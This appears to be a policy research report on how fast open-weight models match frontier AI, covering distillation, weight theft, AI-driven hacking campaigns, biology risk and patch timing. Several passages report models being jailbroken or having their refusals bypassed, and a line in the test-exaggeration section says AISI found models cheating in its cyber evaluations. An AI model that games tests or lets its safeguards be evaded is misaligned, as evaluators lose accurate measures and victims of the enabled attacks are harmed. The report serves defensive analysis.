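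Chinese developers also build on each other's open-weight models. People quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek supplies a base model, which has been through pre-training only, and other companies close most of the remaining gap with post-training. This lets them skip pre-training, the most expensive stage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, observed that many Chinese companies came close to the best open-weight models within about six months, some having started only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). Building on DeepSeek's base model would help explain that speed. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, the companies that build on them would probably fall behind sooner than DeepSeek itself.

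Researchers who change employers take with them what their old company never published, including which ideas failed. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way for efficiency improvements to spread. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, which can pay more. Junior researchers earn roughly twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. High pay and keeping secrets within small teams would both slow the spread of knowledge through hiring, though nobody has measured how many months such hiring takes off a lead.

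### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In its original form, one model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the other assigns to every possible next word. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), small models trained this way were competitive with similar models while using up to ten times less compute. But developers of closed models do not give customers those probabilities, so a rival can train only on the text of the answers. Most people in the dispute between American and Chinese companies use "distillation" to mean this kind of training on text.

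A student model generally learns more when its training data includes more of the teacher model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model on solutions written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On school-level word problems, the small model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the worked solutions. On harder competition problems, the worked solutions helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12 and 16%. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full reasoning, but usually more than training on answers alone. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, which can slow distillation.

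In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade responses, so that the grades could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

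Anthropic later accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, nearly twice the total for the three companies in February. OpenAI has made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek, according to Just Security.

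In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, while defending distillation in general as a legitimate way to make smaller models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said it would be almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable 5 in that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is a good argument against Fable 5 as the basis of the whole model, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers for some late post-training, or used older Claude models earlier. Other researchers noted the lack of public evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

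Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation against it, and much of the public defence has come from the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry denied the charge over K3 and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral, common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

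The ministry is right that the practice is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and recalls that Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert objects to the fake accounts and the attempts to extract hidden reasoning, but would call them abuse of access to avoid giving ordinary distillation a bad name. Anthropic's figures are still the most detailed evidence of what the Chinese companies did. However, Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, which outsiders cannot check, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and supports export controls.

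### How much distillation matters

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the followers gained. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could improve a model noticeably. By comparison, one post-training dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, has 20 billion. But using the data well is a research problem, and training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse. Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

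Epoch AI gives distillation somewhat more weight. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute might keep up, and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Under the formula, a threefold saving in compute would equal three to six months of catch-up time, depending on how fast the follower's own compute grows. That estimate is probably too high, because the best estimate of *a* already includes some gains from training on other models' outputs. Half of it would still be a large part of a seven-month lag.

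Distillation works best for a narrow skill that the follower has not yet learned to train. Broad knowledge transfers less well, especially to a much smaller model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters performed fairly close to R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A follower can therefore look much closer to the leader than it is by choosing tests that favor its model.

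A model also has to learn some things from its own mistakes. Developers train their best models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. Claude can supply the tasks and grades, but the follower's own model must make the attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. This may be why open-weight models lag further on long autonomous attacks than on short hacking tasks, though there are other possible reasons. Moonshot admitted that K3 had a noticeable gap in user experience compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

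In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Stronger evidence came later, when K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. It did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters against hacking. Unless Moonshot got around those filters, K3.1 Pro can't have learned much hacking directly from Anthropic's newest model. More likely, the skill came with general ability in programming and long tasks, which Anthropic sells to the public.

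Blocking distillation is difficult. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so companies there buy access through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic has responded by automating detection, tightening identity checks and sharing evidence with other companies. A developer could also keep its best model for itself or a few trusted customers, but it would lose most of its sales.

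Even successfully blocking distillation might not help the leader for long. The investor Kevin Xu, whose view Lambert reports, thinks that companies dependent on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and that cutting them off could force them to learn. Limited compute seems to constrain followers more than losing distillation would. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

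### Stolen weights and AI-assisted research

Stealing the weights would eliminate the lag at once. The thief would get the complete model, including whatever distillation fails to transfer, and could remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would not have the data, methods and experience to build the next one. Only good security can delay theft, which doesn't depend on falling training costs.

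Stolen weights are unlikely to explain the lags measured so far. The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba concern Claude's answers, not its weights. A stolen model released under a company's own name would also match the original on both public and private tests, but Chinese models do noticeably worse on the private ones. A government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to release it, so the theft could be missing from every published comparison.

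Leading models also help researchers write code, run experiments and prepare data. Followers get this help whenever they can buy access to a leading model or evade the restrictions on it, and they can use open-weight models freely. The gains may be growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Those figures are for a leading developer, and nobody has published comparable ones for followers such as Moonshot or Z.ai.

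This channel could eventually favour the leaders, because they have their own models before anyone else does and can run many more copies of them. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the benefit noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In the formula, the leader would have a higher *a* than the follower, and the follower could no longer count on last year's savings arriving on time.

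## When does a capability that spreads become usable for serious harm?

Matching the leader on a hacking test does not by itself put anyone in danger. Four things have to happen before a capability causes serious harm:

1. A model becomes good enough at a task that attackers need done.
2. Attackers get that model without safeguards, or find a way around the safeguards.
3. They build it into a working operation, with targets, tools and some way to use what they steal.
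4. The operation reaches a victim whose defences fail.

A lead delays only attackers' access to the model without safeguards. A criminal gang that wanted the skills of Mythos Preview in April 2026 had to wait for a comparable open-weight model, but it could start building its operation at once. Anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which organises AI agents to carry out an attack, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An attacker who already runs such a system can probably switch to a better model soon after its weights appear, so the need to build an operation may give defenders little extra time.

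Organisations also have to install security fixes during a lead for it to make their computers safer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security fixes monthly or more often. At a site that installs them once a quarter, a four-month lead may cover a single round of fixes.

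Attackers can also avoid waiting for a capability to spread by gaining access to a closed model. Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to one.

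### Why faster progress makes the same lag matter more

AISI tracks a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

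If the leader's horizon doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

For a lag of six months, the factor is about 1.7 when the horizon doubles every eight months and about 2.8 when it doubles every four. Attackers gain the same factor over the next six months, as open-weight models make the improvement the leader has just made. For the same lag, a company that prepares only for today's attacks will therefore be further out of date in six months if progress is fast.

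Faster progress also makes the first warning come sooner. Suppose the best open-weight model can do one-hour tasks, and a model that can do four-hour tasks could break into a hospital's network. Open-weight models are two doublings away from that level, which means 16 months at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. In both cases, a closed model reaches it six months earlier, which gives the first warning. The hospital has ten months to prepare before that warning at the slower pace, and only two at the faster one.

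IAPS writes that the UK government puts the doubling time for AI hacking skills at four months, and a commentator quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* attributes the same figure to AISI. AISI's own account gives a slightly slower pace. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure closest to four months in that account is for software engineering in general, where AISI calculated 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

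Both of AISI's hacking estimates are now out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which holds back the newest models most. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of about three months, though the two figures cover different periods.

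Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a slower pace. It estimated that models' time horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023.

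The table applies the formula to lags within the range of four to seven months that testers have mostly found in hacking.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
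| 4 months | The figure quoted by IAPS | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 3 months | Rough estimate for 50 million tokens per task | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |

Forecasts that assume a constant lag have done fairly well so far. After Mythos Preview appeared, IAPS assumed a seven-month lag and warned that America's adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos by November or sooner. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 in June, and K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos in early November.

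### Autonomy replaces skilled labour

A single hacking campaign can occupy human operators for days or weeks, according to IAPS, and the shortage of skilled operators has limited the number of campaigns. A model that only gives advice does little to change this, because someone still has to understand the advice and act on it. Once a model can carry out the whole campaign, the shortage no longer limits anyone who has the model, including people who already had a motive but lacked the skill or staff.

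Models' ability to complete a long attack can grow suddenly even if they improve steadily. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed in more than half. Real attacks would succeed more often at the same per-step accuracy, because a model can often retry a failed step.

Something similar happened on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never got past step 22. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps, little more than a third higher, but completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six in ten attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control systems that no model had finished before, in three of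 ten attempts.

Other closed models soon caught up. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and by August UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5, and both nearly finished on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In early April, Anthropic had given a model that could complete the test to only about fifty organisations, but by the end of July anyone could download Kimi K3, which could also complete it, though less reliably.

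AI labour is also cheap. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a human would need, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, a billion tokens would cost about $460. GLM-5.2 stalls long before finishing a week's work, but an open-weight model that could finish the work at a similar price would cost far less than a security expert.

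Nobody knows exactly how long the newest models can work alone. AISI put the frontier's hacking horizon at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The longer figure is especially uncertain because the test suite AISI described in May had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

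METR has the same problem with software tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, METR was warning in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its results increasingly depended on how they were analysed. Correcting one mistake had cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours at 50% reliability, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When Metavert checked METR's data in October, the last logged update was from 8 May, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

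### Documented misuse in 2026

Attackers are already using AI in place of staff. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the spring, one French-speaking hacker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker stole records of party donors and members, then built a search engine that let users search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

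A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations around the world. In one month, its AI system flagged more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate collected credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

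Spies used AI in much the same way. A Russian-speaking operation, which public reporting links to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents replaced tools that security products had begun to detect, so each detection may have protected defenders for less time than before. IAPS describes a separate case from early 2026 in which one attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months.

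Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. According to IAPS, AI did 80 to 90% of the group's work. Within a year, Anthropic was finding similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on a kind of attack new to defenders. So far, autonomy has mainly let attackers work faster and against more victims at once. That can still do great harm, because attackers can now target victims who were once not worth an expert's time.

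Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The company also sees only what people do with Claude. There is much less evidence about how people misuse open-weight models, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

The week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, a security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it.

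None of this proves that anyone has carried out a serious attack with GLM-5.2. But the French-speaking hacker worked in the spring, when Opus 4.6 was still one of the strongest publicly available Claude models. GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so a similar campaign probably no longer needs stolen keys. The delay that a lead provides has already ended for attacks of this kind.

### Why the chain is longer in biology

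Biology seems less urgent than hacking, although test scores alone would suggest that they are equally urgent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. But AISI also cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

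The best evidence about beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but developers have released several stronger generations since. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If half the novices had AI help, a trial of this size would miss a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% about three times out of four. And because the trial tested novices, it doesn't measure how much a trained scientist would gain.

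Biological capabilities take longer than hacking capabilities to become usable for serious harm because part of the work is physical. A model attacking a computer can often tell at once whether a step has worked, and can try again within seconds. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may wait days or weeks to learn that an experiment has failed. AISI found that extra computing helps models most where they can check their own work, as in programming and hacking, and suggests that it may help less where feedback is slow or unreliable.

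In hacking, therefore, the wait for an open-weight model can make up most of the delay between the first demonstration of a capability and its misuse. In biology, the wait is probably a much smaller part of the delay, and the physical work would remain even if open-weight models had no lag. But a successful biological attack could be far worse than a data theft, so even a small chance of one matters.

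Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for new types. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

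If Anthropic is right, there is not yet a model that followers need to catch up with in designing new weapons, but they may not be far from the lower threshold. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Removing dangerous data before training may help. AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but warned that later retraining might undo it.

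People who already have a laboratory have far fewer steps left before they could cause serious harm. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. The scientists got around the company's ban on use in their regions. In one case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses in about an hour. In another, Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to weaker models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help.

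Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a stronger model could make the most difference to trained scientists with access to laboratories, and the trial with novices did not include them.

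### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics can point out that much real AI-assisted crime is poorly done. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June 2026 that many of the AI-generated attack tools researchers had found in use "just aren't that good right now". Baker thought most hackers still lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

The tests are also easier than real attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some high scores may overstate the models' hacking skill. Time horizons also rest partly on estimates, because AISI timed human experts on only about a third of its tasks.

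In other ways, the tests understate what models can do. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond its limit of 100 million. An attacker can use more tokens than that and can add software designed to keep a model on task. According to IAPS, small models from as early as late 2024 completed other simulated networks with such software.

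The lack of active defenders is the more serious objection. AISI's December tests on better-defended networks only partly address it, because neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one. A well-guarded company may therefore still be safe from an attack that a model carries out alone. But many of the victims in 2026 were not well guarded, and attackers got in through stolen passwords and flaws that already had fixes.

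A few criminals who use AI well can do a great deal of damage, as one person did by getting inside 14 organisations. The total harm therefore does not depend on how well the average criminal uses AI, though Baker may well be right about most criminals.

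## What can defenders do before attackers have the same capability?

When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, defenders learn what attackers will probably be able to do some months later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

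In 2026, defenders had about five months before AI that can build complete attacks on software was due to become openly available. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build such attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI's cyber index puts it level with earlier closed models.

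During those months, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a flaw leaves users exposed until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

### Preparing for models to spread

Toner argues against nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

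Toner replies that such a strategy has to control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid. Governments can monitor the frontier because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling, so the number of people to monitor keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until governments have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

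Toner estimated that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer chips matched the frontier's general performance within a year. The blogger jyn estimated in September 2026 that GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000, though there were no hacking scores for it yet.

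Toner supports limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models closed at first. A delay makes the buffer end later, and better forecasting makes it start earlier. If defenders learn in March what a model will be able to do in April, they gain as much time as they would from delaying the model's spread by a month, without restricting anyone's access.

The buffer can still be too short. Toner warns that society may face several new threats at once, or that someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

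Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the lead a smaller role. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. Harm follows a chain, in which someone uses the AI, the use succeeds in doing some initial damage, and the damage has wider effects. Society can intervene before each of these steps:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers.
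- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example through better security software and shared warnings.
- Remedy limits the consequences of a successful attack, for example through spare equipment, compensation and plans for rapid repair.

Toner treats the end of the lead as a deadline for this work. Bernardi and colleagues see the lead as a chance to do some of it before any harm occurs, but think it has to continue after the lead ends. This difference affects what to do first. A security fix that arrives after an attack is nearly useless to the victim, whereas a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off whenever the attack comes and whichever model the attackers use.

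### When is a lead long enough to repair a flaw?

Suppose defenders receive a new model today and attackers receive an equally good one after a lag of *L* days. The attackers then need *P* days to prepare an attack on a particular flaw. The defenders need *F* days to find the flaw, *R* days to repair it and *I* days to get the repair installed. They are in time if

*L* + *P* > *F* + *R* + *I*

AI has made *P* much smaller. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. In 2026 a model can develop an exploit in hours or days, so defenders have lost about a month even where the lag has stayed the same. Attackers can organise the rest of the operation while they wait for the model.

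Take a lag of five months, or 150 days, and allow attackers two days to prepare. The defenders then have 152 days. The case of a browser that updates itself is fairly easy to work out:

- Finding takes 14 days. That is how long Claude Opus 4.6 took to find 22 flaws in Firefox, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*.
- Repairing takes 30 days, which is an assumption.
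- Installing also takes 30 days. In the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a fix appearing in the public code and its release was 19 days. Firefox then downloads the update by itself, but the user has to restart the browser. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers, forces a restart on day 11, which serves here as a stand-in.

The total is 74 days, so the browser's users are safe with 78 days to spare.

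Installation times for industrial equipment are harder to estimate because nobody seems to have published a typical figure in days. Many of these machines can only be updated during planned maintenance, and some run software that only the manufacturer can change. Few owners install fixes even once a month, according to the survey cited by IAPS. The table therefore uses different maintenance schedules and keeps the same 44 days for finding and repairing the flaw. The last column also assumes that sites' maintenance dates are spread evenly over the year.

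| System | Longest wait to install | Total time | Result with 152 days available | Share protected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 days | 74 days | 78 days to spare | All |
| Equipment updated every three months | 91 days | 135 days | 17 days to spare | All |
| Equipment updated twice a year | 182 days | 226 days | Up to 74 days late | About 59% |
| Equipment updated once a year | 365 days | 409 days | Up to 257 days late | About 30% |

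If the repair takes 60 days instead of 30, even some of the sites that update every three months will be late. Even with a longer lead of seven months, the slowest sites that update twice a year would miss the deadline by 14 days. Most of the delay at these sites comes from waiting for scheduled maintenance, and their owners can shorten that wait more easily than anyone can lengthen the lead.

### Finding flaws has sped up more than repairing them

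Firefox shows how much a well-staffed organisation can do with early access. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the browser's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs. These were 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150, and about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found internally. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the rest with other models and older methods. Some of the credit belongs to a system Mozilla had already built, which sends AI agents to search different parts of the code, tests what they find and discards duplicates. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model.

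Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 as high severity, meaning that visiting a web page could be enough to trigger them. Few would have been enough on their own to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection and attackers usually need to combine flaws. Mozilla does not know how many flaws remain and is still finding more.

Over 100 people contributed code to this effort. Searching for flaws is easy to automate because a computer can check the results. A model proposes a flaw, writes a test and checks whether the program crashes, and hundreds of copies can do this at once. Ben Asher and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found its first Firefox flaw after 20 minutes, and that by the time Anthropic's staff had checked and reported it, the model had found 50 more ways to crash the program.

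A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Models can write repairs too, and automatic tests catch many mistakes, but Ben Asher and colleagues advise developers to review an AI's repair as carefully as one from any other outside contributor. Mozilla had enough engineers to do that. A free program with one or two volunteer maintainers may receive as many reports and have nobody available to handle them.

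Installing fixes is the step that has sped up least. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that administrators must test a fix before installing it, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Some critical systems also need an engineer to visit in person, as jyn notes, or must be updated gradually to keep the service running.

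Ee and Kraprayoon think that access to a strong model is of little use to most hospitals and water companies, which need finished tools that work with their equipment and people who can install them. They want governments to decide which services to protect first, pay for these tools and send engineers to organisations that can't afford their own. One American programme, run by the health research agency ARPA-H, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Such programmes have to begin well before a dangerous model appears, because training staff alone can take years.

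### How a published fix helps attackers

Once a fix is visible, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which part changed and work out what was wrong with it. This is much easier than searching the whole program for an unknown flaw. Users are exposed during the patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's models, with their safeguards switched off, could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack). Mythos Preview succeeded with 8 of 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 with two and Opus 4.6 with one. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The release containing the first of those fixes was still 18 days away.

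Mythos Preview also built working exploits from 8 of 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The exploits gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Windows should be harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, and no other model succeeded with any of the fixes.

Turning these 16 results into successful attacks would take more work. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs websites' code, without the protections around it, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the computer. An attacker would also have to choose victims and avoid detection. But writing exploits used to require scarce experts, and most companies' update schedules depend on it being slow.

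Five months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could attack the full Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the victim's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, with a 48-hour limit on each attempt, and no company hosting the model stopped the work.

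The $1,000 figure makes the attacks look somewhat easier than they were. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not know about. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000 of computing. Even so, a criminal group could afford these sums, and newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may do better.

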